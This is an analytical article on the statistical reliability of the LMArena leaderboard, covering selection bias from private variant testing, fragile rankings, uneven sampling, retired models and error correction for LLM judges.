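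Private testing extended beyond one company and one month. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models. Singh and colleagues also point to November 2024, when an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook first place on the 21st. They argue that Google could hardly have regained the lead so quickly without testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but the dates alone don't prove it.

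Cohere, where several of the researchers work, competes with the companies that tested the most variants. Its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th when the paper came out, according to The Logic. The project began after Cohere noticed that one of its models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals' models. When the team asked the organisers about this in November 2024, it learned that some developers were testing several private variants. Cohere's four variants were part of the team's own experiments. Cohere's stake in the rankings is a reason to check the paper's interpretations carefully, but the organisers did not dispute the count of 27 in their published reply.

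### The best of several noisy scores

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so two identical models will usually get slightly different scores. If a developer submits both and publishes only the higher score, that score will be too high on average, even though each battle was fair.

The size of the random error follows from the Bradley-Terry model. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with well-known scores, the standard error is roughly:

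standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

That gives 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. (Ties make the true error somewhat smaller.)

Suppose the scores of two identical variants each have a standard error of 10 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 14.1 points, so the average gap is about 11 points. The higher score is, on average, too high by half that gap, or about 6 points.

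With more variants, the highest score is further above the average:

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess, 1,200 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few variants. If only the 17 Meta variants that appeared most often were real candidates, the excess at 1,200 votes would be 18 points instead of 20. Singh and colleagues recommend a limit of three variants at a time, which would reduce the excess to 8 points.

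Publishing only the best of several private scores can put the weaker of two models first. Suppose company A's model has a true score of 1,490 and company B's has 1,500. If A tests ten identical copies, each with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest score, its expected published score is about 1,505. If B tests one copy, its expected score is 1,500. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the weaker of two model families also ranks higher because its developer chose from several private variants.

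The Arena's confidence intervals don't correct for selective publication. The Arena calculates a model's interval as if the developer had tested only that model, so the interval is centred on a score that is too high.

New votes reduce the excess because the developer did not use them to choose the variant. If the published score combines old and new votes, the excess falls in proportion to the share of old votes. For 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each, the expected excess is about 16 points at launch. It drops to 8 once the published model has 4,000 votes in total, and to about 3 once it has 10,000. The score is therefore least reliable in the days after launch, when journalists are most likely to report it.

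### Choosing a variant that voters really prefer

A developer that tests 27 versions of a model has usually trained them differently, and voters may prefer some of them to others. If they do, most of the winner's lead can be genuine.

Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error is 10 points as before. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of them is about 45 points above average. True differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance. On average, about 36 of the 45 points will therefore remain after new votes come in, and the other 9 are luck.

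The company has gained much more than it would from testing identical copies, but its published score is more accurate. The organisers and their critics disagree mainly about how to describe that gain. In a post quoted by The Logic, LMArena argued that testing helps developers find the variant its community likes best and doesn't bias the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues object that companies with more attempts have an advantage over those with fewer, and may be adapting their models to the Arena instead of improving them generally.

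Both arguments can be correct. If a ranking is meant to show which models Arena visitors prefer, a variant chosen because they prefer it deserves its rank. But visitors may have preferred it for the length or tone of its answers. Someone who treats the Arena score as a measure of general quality would then overestimate the model, however many votes it had.

### The simulated gain and the Aya Vision tests

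Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of private testing by simulating variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. In the 12 May 2025 version of their paper, the summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. These results are incompatible because a developer can't gain less by testing more variants from the same family. The 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version, which the organisers criticised for claiming a gain of that size. The abstract that Singh and colleagues published later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives neither figure.

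Only part of the 50-point gain is error. Choosing the best of 20 variants gains that much only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If random error had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 43 points of the gain would come from real differences between the variants. The simulated gain therefore depends mainly on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and there is no public data on how much Meta's or Google's variants differed.

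The team also ran two tests on the real Arena in March 2025, using versions of Cohere's Aya Vision models. In the first, it submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. In the second, it submitted two different versions, both candidates for release.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
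| Aya Vision 32B, different versions | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what we would expect from chance. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, and two identical models with that error differ by 12 points on average. The test therefore doesn't reveal a fault in the Arena's calculations, but it does show that a developer with two copies of a small model could have moved up four places by hiding the lower score.

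The 38-point gap in the second test is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version. However, Singh and colleagues describe these two as the "extreme ends" of the scores the models obtained. If they picked the widest gap from several readings, the gap is weaker evidence of a preference than that calculation suggests.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had earned the model's high place on the Arena. The downloadable version reportedly ranked around 32nd when the organisers added it a few days later. Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract matches Meta's launch, describing a company that tested 27 private variants before publicly releasing a model that ranked second.

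In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It added that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its policies.

Random error can't explain a fall of about 30 places. Voters liked the experimental model, and its score may have accurately measured how much they liked it, but readers mistook that score for the score of a model they could use.

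This kind of mismatch can distort a validation test. A benchmark's designers would normally download the public model and compare its result with the Arena score listed under the same name. Suppose their benchmark ranks 20 models correctly, but the Arena lists one of them second when it belongs in 15th place. That one Arena error lowers the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 1 to 0.86.

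### The organisers' reply

Arena published a reply to the first version of "The Leaderboard Illusion". Its main objections were:

| Claim in the paper | Organisers' answer |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
| Identical models can get substantially different scores | The two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, which the paper left out |
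| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy was unstated | The rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and an LLM judge, with no human votes |
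| Open-source models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure omits open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Including them gives 40.9% |

The estimate of 11 points is reasonable, since the rough formula gives 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and ties would lower that. The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says they simulated identical submissions using real Arena data. They also point out that the paper's simulation mixed true differences between variants with random error, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find the best variant.

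But the organisers' estimate assumes a minimum of 3,000 votes. According to their reply, the site had been announcing scores for privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore depend entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose the variant. With the current minimum of 1,000 votes, the formula gives an excess of 25 points for 50 variants.

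The organisers are right about the identical copies, and the paper's 12 May version addresses this objection by including the intervals. The organisers had also complained that the earlier simulation only drew random scores from a bell curve. The 12 May version describes a simulation that generates battles and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them.

Both sides are partly right about whether the policy was secret. The organisers had published rules for testing unreleased models, but in their reply they promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants. A company could have read the 2024 rules without realising that this was allowed. Even if every company is allowed to test multiple variants, this helps only those that know about it and have several models to test.

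The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues separate fully open-source models from those whose developers release only the weights, and give figures for both.

Singh and colleagues stood by their main criticism. In the May version, they still ask the organisers to publish the score of every private variant and to set a public limit on how many a company can test at once. Sara Hooker, the paper's senior author, told BetaKit that the Arena had shown "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings".

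### The rules in late 2026

Arena has added warnings and tightened the rules on which model a score describes, but developers can still test several variants and keep the results private. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints" and sets no maximum. Arena sends the results only to the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Developers can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends.

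Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes. In their original reply, the organisers had proposed a label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, to be removed after 2,000 new votes. The actual rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many new votes are required.

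Labelling a score warns readers but does not correct it. Arena could remove the excess by counting only votes cast after a model's release, since the developer could not have used those votes to choose which model to release. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its specialised leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

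The rules on the Maverick problem are stricter. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September had no procedure for listing a model before its public release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, allows such listings under several conditions. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it plans to release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds that the two differ, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

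Anyone can run a model with public weights and compare its answers with those from the Arena. For a model available only through a company's service, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's confirmation. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's style, but the current policy doesn't mention this option.

### The Arena's commercial position

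Some of the companies on the leaderboard pay the Arena for evaluations, which were bringing in about $100 million a year by June 2026. The Wikipedia article *Arena (AI platform)* reports that the Arena also raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, at a $600 million valuation, and another $150 million in a round announced in January 2026.

This gives the Arena a conflict of interest, though none of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a better score. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, and a company can't pay them through the Arena to prefer its answers. The business also depends on people trusting the public leaderboard, so the owners would lose a lot if they were caught changing it.

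However, the organisers make decisions that affect their customers' scores. They decide how many variants they have capacity to test, when to remove a "preliminary" label, and whether a released model differs enough from the tested one to come off the leaderboard. The Decoder quotes them as saying they try to meet all the testing requests they receive, within their capacity. Outsiders can't check how they divide that capacity, because Arena doesn't publish the number of variants each company tests or the scores of variants that are never released.

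Publishing the private test scores would let researchers calculate the selection effect for each company. It would also make private testing less attractive, since companies could no longer hide weak results. That might reduce the value of a service the Arena sells.

### How much bias changes a benchmark's correlation

Suppose a benchmark reproduces every model's true score perfectly, but half of the models it is compared on have inflated Arena scores. If B is the size of the inflation, s is the standard deviation of the true scores, and the inflation is unrelated to how good the models are, the expected Pearson correlation is:

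r = s / √(s² + (B/2)²)

The correlation r falls from 1 to 0.95 when the bias B is about two thirds of the standard deviation s. Across a wide range of models with a standard deviation of 100 points, that requires a bias of 66 points. Among the top fifteen models on the Arena in November 2026, where the standard deviation is probably about 10 points, a bias of less than 7 points is enough. A developer can gain nearly that much by testing two identical variants and keeping the one that scores higher after 1,200 votes.

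| Inflation in half of the models | How it could arise | Correlation, wide range (s = 100) | Correlation, top of the table (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Best of 2 identical variants, 1,200 votes each | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 11 points | Organisers' estimate for 50 variants | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 20 points | Best of 27 identical variants, 1,200 votes each | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 50 points | Singh and colleagues' simulation of 20 variants | 0.97 | 0.37 |

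The last row overstates the error, because much of the simulated gain comes from variants that voters really prefer. The table also assumes that only half of the models near the top benefit. If their developers all test about the same number of variants, the scores will be inflated by similar amounts and the models' order will hardly change. The largest errors will occur when a heavily tested model is close in score to one that its developer submitted only once, or when a new model is close to an older one with many votes.

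Private testing therefore gives little reason to doubt the high correlations that benchmark designers reported across a wide range of models in 2024. It matters more for recent comparisons between strong models, but it can't explain all the disagreement there either. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared five judges with the same Arena ranking, Kendall's tau differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

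How selective publication affects a benchmark's correlation with Arena depends on why the published variant won. Luck in the Arena votes changes the model's Arena score but not its benchmark score, so it usually makes a good benchmark look worse than it is. But if a company chooses the variant whose style voters like, and the LLM judge also favors that style, the model will rise in both rankings and the correlation will stay high.

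A benchmark's designers can reduce the problem by leaving out models with preliminary scores, or by repeating the comparison a few months later, when most of the votes date from after release. They should also confirm that they tested the same version the Arena ranked. A later ranking or more votes would not have corrected a comparison between the downloadable Maverick's benchmark score and the experimental model's Arena score.

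## How stable the Arena ranking is

Deleting two votes out of 57,477 changes which model ranks first in a public set of Chatbot Arena data. The top two models in that set were practically tied, so the change is little evidence about how stable the ranking is as a whole. Retiring old models while visitors' prompts change can cause larger errors, which the Arena's confidence intervals don't account for. Random noise in the votes also limits how closely any benchmark can match the Arena's ranking, but the limit is severe only when the models are close in strength.

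### Deleting the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. (This team, from MIT and IBM, is not the one that ran RSI Arena.) They could not try every combination, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose just two votes from 57,477. They used a shortcut instead:

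1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. Pick one language model inside the top places and one outside, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
2. For each vote, estimate how the gap between the two scores would change if that vote counted slightly less.
3. Delete the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry model again to the remaining votes, and check whether the two models have changed places.

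Because of the last step, every reported change is real. But the shortcut adds up the effects of single votes, so it can miss votes that matter only in combination, and the true minimum may be smaller than the published number.

A simplified formula shows which votes matter most. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's score by about:

change in points ≈ −174 · (y − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

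Here y is 1 if the model won that battle and 0 if it lost, p is its chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model, and the sum covers all the model's battles. Deleting a loss has the largest effect when the model was very likely to win. For a model with 2,000 battles, mostly against equally strong opponents, the sum is about 500. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent raises the model's score by 0.17 points, and deleting one to an opponent it should beat 80% of the time raises it by 0.28.

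The two votes that changed first place were surprising losses of this kind. The runner-up, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, had lost to two small models: Vicuna-13B on a request about packaging Python code, and StripedHyena on a request for C++ project ideas. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated the GPT-4 Turbo answer clearly better both times. Removing the two losses moved the runner-up into first place, ahead of another preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

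| Data | Judge | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | None | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
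| Tennis (ATP) | None | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Deleting three human votes from Chatbot Arena also changed which models ranked in the top five, and deleting one changed which ranked in the top ten. Changing which models ranked in the top three required deleting 29 votes.

Rankings from LLM judges' verdicts were less sensitive than rankings from human votes at some boundaries and more sensitive at others. The basketball ranking was also fragile, and it is based on game results rather than votes, so fragility can occur without chatbots or careless voters.

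Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's top ranking was harder to overturn because the benchmark used expert judges and carefully written questions. The size of the lead is at least as good an explanation. MT-Bench compared only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the runner-up, Claude v1. Each model had about 1,100 battles on average, so by the simplified formula, a lead that takes 92 votes to overturn is roughly 30 points or more. On Chatbot Arena, the lead that two votes overturned was probably less than a point.

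### Near-ties and confidence intervals

A half-point lead is meaningless when each score has a standard error of about 8 points, as it does after 2,000 battles. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two such models runs from about 22 points in favour of one to 22 points in favour of the other. A reader who checked the intervals would already have treated the models as tied, and would learn little from hearing that two votes decided their order.

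The team's tests support this reading. When they removed the runner-up from the data, they had to delete 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to delete 63. That is still only 0.1% of the votes, so near-ties explain much of the fragility but not all of it.

The rest comes from choosing the worst possible votes to delete. Suppose two models have n battles each, mostly against equals, and the leader is ahead by two standard errors, which is usually enough to call a lead real. By the simplified formula, deleting about 2.8·√n of the runner-up's losses closes the gap. That is about 126 votes, or 6% of the runner-up's total, for 2,000 battles, and 400 votes, or 2%, for 20,000. More data therefore makes the ranking more precise but reduces the fraction of votes that could overturn a two-standard-error lead. The fact that deleting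 a tiny percentage of votes can change a ranking is not enough to show that the ranking is unreliable.

Deleting votes at random gives very different results. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, and the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, including the Arena battles judged by LLMs, the leader stayed first in all 100.

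A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if the Arena collected a new random sample of votes. The worst-case test measures how much the result depends on a few votes in the existing sample. It can be useful even when the intervals are narrow, because the usual interval assumes that votes are independent, and one person may cast many of them. The test also identifies the votes that decided a ranking, so someone can read and check them.

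Chatbot Arena has long published ranks that allow for uncertainty. Under the older rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Deleting 29 votes changed which models shared it. This is less serious than a change of winner, because any cut-off will leave some model just short of it. Arena now gives each model a unique rank and a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

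A tie at the top of the Arena ranking hardly matters when validating a benchmark by rank correlation, because swapping two neighbouring models in a list of 20 lowers a perfect Spearman correlation by only 0.0015. The tie matters a great deal if the designer claims that the benchmark picks the same winner as the Arena.

Votes can also be dishonest. Researchers have shown that coordinated voting can move models' ranks, and the organisers have added defences against it.

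### Some models appear far more often than others

Singh and colleagues estimated how often the site showed each model, using battles their script had collected in early 2025. For each day with at least 100 battles, they calculated the share that included each model, then compared each company's highest daily share. This was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

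The tenfold difference is a rough estimate. The OpenAI figure is 34 battles out of 100 on one day. The Reka figure is 5 out of 151, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Comparing each company's best day also favours companies with many models. A model's age probably mattered as much as its maker. GPT-4.5 reached 34% just after its release, while the older GPT-4o mini never passed 4.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never passed 1.7%.

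LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the site shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from September 2025 adds that public models with more uncertain scores are also more likely to appear, and that reweighting in the regression keeps the scores unbiased no matter how the site chooses the pairs.

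Reweighting can correct an average, but it doesn't add votes for models that have few. If one model appears ten times as often as another, it might have 10,000 votes when the other has 1,000, giving standard errors of about 3.5 and 11 points. The second score isn't necessarily biased, but it is about three times as uncertain, so when a benchmark disagrees with it, the error may be in the Arena score.

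Singh and colleagues objected that the site's sampling didn't follow the uncertainty-reducing rule in the organisers' 2024 paper. A rule that also favours high scores uses votes on models that are already well measured. But it helps a leaderboard separate the top models, where the gaps are smallest and need the most votes to resolve.

Unequal sampling also affects who receives the Arena's data. The same team estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. A developer that serves its model through its own system sees every prompt the Arena sends, but developers whose models run on someone else's system could ask for only 20% of the data on their models.

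More data could help a company prepare for future battles because some prompts recur. In Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Testing more private variants further increases a company's share of the data.

### Retired models and a changing mix of prompts

The Arena stops showing most models after a while. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged no more than ten battles, although the organisers' code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as "silently deprecated". The Arena had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, so a proprietary model was between one and a half and two times as likely as an open one to remain in use.

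In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models clearly. It commits to a public list in its September 2025 policy, and its changelog now directs readers to GitHub for these updates. The policy still lets the organisers retire a model for several reasons, such as a newer version in the same series or better and cheaper models from other companies.

A public list of retired models makes retirements easier to check, but a retired model's score still depends on prompts sent while it was active, which may differ from today's. Prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

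Suppose models A and C are equally good. Each wins 50% of its battles against model B on English prompts and 80% on Russian ones. In the first period, every prompt is in English, A meets B, and they finish level. The Arena then retires A and adds C. In the second period, half the prompts are in Russian, so C beats B in 65% of battles:

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65

A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 108 points, so the Bradley-Terry model puts C 108 points above B. Because it also puts A level with B, it ranks C 108 points above A, although A and C are equally good. More votes of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

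Keeping A in use would have removed most of the error. Suppose A and B met 1,000 times in the first period, and then each of the three pairs met 1,000 times in the second. The fitted gap between A and C would be about 21 points and would shrink further with more battles. Reweighting the pairs can't replace those battles, because A never received a Russian prompt. A separate ranking for English prompts would work, since all three models would tie.

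Real errors should usually be smaller than in the example. If Russian prompts had risen only to 15%, the gap would be 31 points. The example also connects A and C through a single model, while a real model has many opponents whose strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. Still, 31 points is nearly as large as the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but 20% of the time on the second. The battles shifted gradually from the first task to the second, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but the team did not estimate how much retirements had distorted the real leaderboard.

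They also tested what happens when too few battles connect the models. Bradley-Terry scores are unique only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In a simulation with seven models, the ranking matched the true strengths when every pair could meet, but misplaced four models when most pairs could not. They warn that retiring many models could produce such gaps on the Arena. They did not find that this had happened, and it is less likely because the organisers keep old battles in the calculation.

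These errors affect validation tests that mix old and new models. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, but the Arena scores of a 2023 model and a 2025 model may be based on quite different prompts, so some of the disagreement between the two rankings may come from the Arena. Confidence intervals don't show this, because they measure only how much the scores would vary with another sample of the same kinds of battles.

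### How noise lowers a correlation

Even a perfect benchmark would not correlate perfectly with the Arena, because random error changes the scores in both. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, described it in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the Arena)

The true correlation is the one we would see with unlimited prompts and votes. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

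reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e is the typical random error of one score. The formula applies to Pearson correlations, and rank correlations behave similarly.

For example, suppose the Arena scores have a random error of 5 points, which corresponds to about 4,800 votes per model. Suppose the benchmark's error is equivalent to 10 Arena points. This is realistic for Arena-Hard, where the interval that LMSYS published for Claude 3 Haiku, 38.7% to 44.0%, converts to an error of about that size. The highest correlation we should expect then depends on how far apart the models are:

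| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability of the Arena | Reliability of the benchmark | Expected correlation if the true one is 1 | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 30 points | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Noise barely affects a benchmark's correlation with the Arena ranking across a wide range of models. But among models as close as the Arena's top fifteen, even a benchmark that measured exactly the right thing would reach a correlation of only about 0.63 on average. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.6 in such a group might therefore be excellent but have too few prompts.

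A correlation as high as the 0.98 reported for length-controlled AlpacaEval limits how much attenuation noise could have caused. Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, the product of the two reliabilities should be at least 0.98², or 0.96, unless chance raised the result. With the errors assumed above, this requires a standard deviation of at least 55 points among the models, so a correlation of 0.98 is a sign that the models differed widely. Correcting for voting noise would also raise the correlation only slightly, from 0.98 to about 0.986 at a standard deviation of 100 points.

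Noise in the Arena ranking can explain some low correlations, but not the poor agreement that Gao and colleagues found on close pairs of models, because they had already removed pairs with no clear order in the Arena.

Correcting a correlation for attenuation is also risky when reliability is low. If a benchmark reached 0.70 among the closely matched models in the last row of the table, dividing by 0.63 would give a corrected correlation of 1.11, which is impossible. Small samples of models make such results more likely. It is safer to report the uncorrected figure alongside the highest value that the noise allows.

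The formula assumes that the errors in the two rankings are independent. If voters and the judge both favour long answers, their shared preference raises the observed correlation, and the formula treats the increase as real agreement. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the Arena scores that remain however many votes are collected. In the example of models A and C, a reliability based on confidence intervals would be close to 1 after enough votes, even though the Arena put two equal models 108 points apart.

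## Checking a judge against human labels on the same answers

People can check a judge directly by labelling the same pairs of answers that it judged. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and to correct a model's win rate for those errors. But the corrected win rate is much less precise than the raw one. In a test of seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, none was accurate enough for the corrected win rate to improve on one calculated from the human labels alone.

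### Two error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results usually differs from the share of people who are sick. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true share.

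For an LLM judge, the true share is θ, the proportion of comparisons in which people prefer the tested model's answer. Two numbers describe the judge:

- q₁ is the chance that the judge picks the tested model's answer when people prefer it.
- q₀ is the chance that the judge picks the opponent's answer when people prefer that one.

The two error rates are 1 − q₁ and 1 − q₀. The win rate p that the judge reports is a mixture of deserved and mistaken wins:

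p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the bias-corrected estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

To estimate q₁ and q₀, a team needs a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. The formula also requires q₀ + q₁ to be more than 1, so it can't correct the results of a judge that does no better than guessing.

Suppose people would prefer the tested model in 500 of 1,000 comparisons. The judge picks it in 450 of those 500, and also in 150 of the 500 where people would prefer the opponent, so it reports a win rate of 60%. The team has human labels only for 200 other comparisons, in which people preferred the model 100 times and the opponent 100 times. The judge agreed with people in 90 of the comparisons the model won and 70 of those the opponent won, so q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.70. The corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70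 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 50%, which matches the true rate.

With these error rates, the judge's raw win rate is too high when the true win rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

### The confidence interval

The corrected win rate is uncertain because the team estimated three quantities from samples. With n judge verdicts, m₁ calibration comparisons in which people preferred the model and m₀ in which they preferred the opponent, its standard error is roughly:

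√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.00024, 0.00053 and 0.00023, and the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when samples are small. With these adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 60%.

An interval based only on the 1,000 raw verdicts would run from 57% to 63%. This is much narrower than the corrected interval, but it excludes the true win rate, and more verdicts would narrow it further around the wrong number. More verdicts would barely narrow the corrected interval, because about three quarters of its variance comes from the calibration set. Even with unlimited verdicts, the corrected interval would run from about 41% to 59%.

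### Six early models on the Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Arena votes for six models from 2023. For each model, they treated the human votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same pairs of answers. They used a random 10% of the pairs for calibration and the other 90% for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, much wider than the gap of about six points between GPT-4 (85.0%) and Claude v1 (78.6%).

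The team then ranked the six models with three other judges and counted how often the whole order matched the voters'.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Raw order correct | Corrected order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never put the six models in the right order. Kendall's tau averaged 0.867, which corresponds to one reversed pair out of 15, so the judge must have swapped two neighbouring models in practically every trial, though the paper doesn't name the swapped models.

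With GPT-4.1, the raw order was usually right and the correction mostly added noise. A larger calibration set helped but left fewer pairs for the raw ranking. The resulting 75% was still below the 86% from the raw verdicts with more data.

The correction can change the order of models only if the judge's error rates differ between them. If the rates are the same for every model, the corrected win rate rises in a straight line with the raw one, so the order stays the same. Suppose model A has the 60% raw win rate from the earlier example, which the correction lowers to 50%. Model B has a raw win rate of 58%, but the judge errs 20% of the time in each direction on B's comparisons. B's corrected win rate is (0.58 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60, or 63%, which puts it ahead of A. A team would need separate human labels for A and B to detect the difference in error rates.

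### When counting the human labels is better

A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report how often people preferred the model. If the true win rate is 50%, the interval would run from 43% to 57%, which is narrower than the corrected interval of 39% to 60%.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with unlimited verdicts does better than this. If the two error rates are equal, the judge must agree with people more than about 85% of the time, and at 85% it helps only when the true win rate is close to 50%. In the MT-Bench study, two human experts agreed with each other only 81% of the time, so a second expert would not have met this threshold.

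The team placed seven judges on this scale using Arena comparisons that involved Alpaca-13B. None reached the region where the correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval's data, GPT-4.1 mini reached that region when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

If a judge agrees with people 75% of the time whichever answer they prefer, correcting its win rates for errors takes three times as many human labels as counting human preferences directly, for the same precision at a true win rate of 50%. The correction can still save labels if a team reuses one calibration set for many models. This helps with estimating win rates but can't repair a ranking, because applying the same two error rates to every model doesn't change their order.

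Prediction-powered inference is a related method that often gives more precise estimates. It takes the judge's win rate and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's verdict across the calibration set. In the example, with 200 calibration comparisons drawn at random, its interval would also run from about 43% to 57%, so the judge would add almost no precision to what the human labels give alone.

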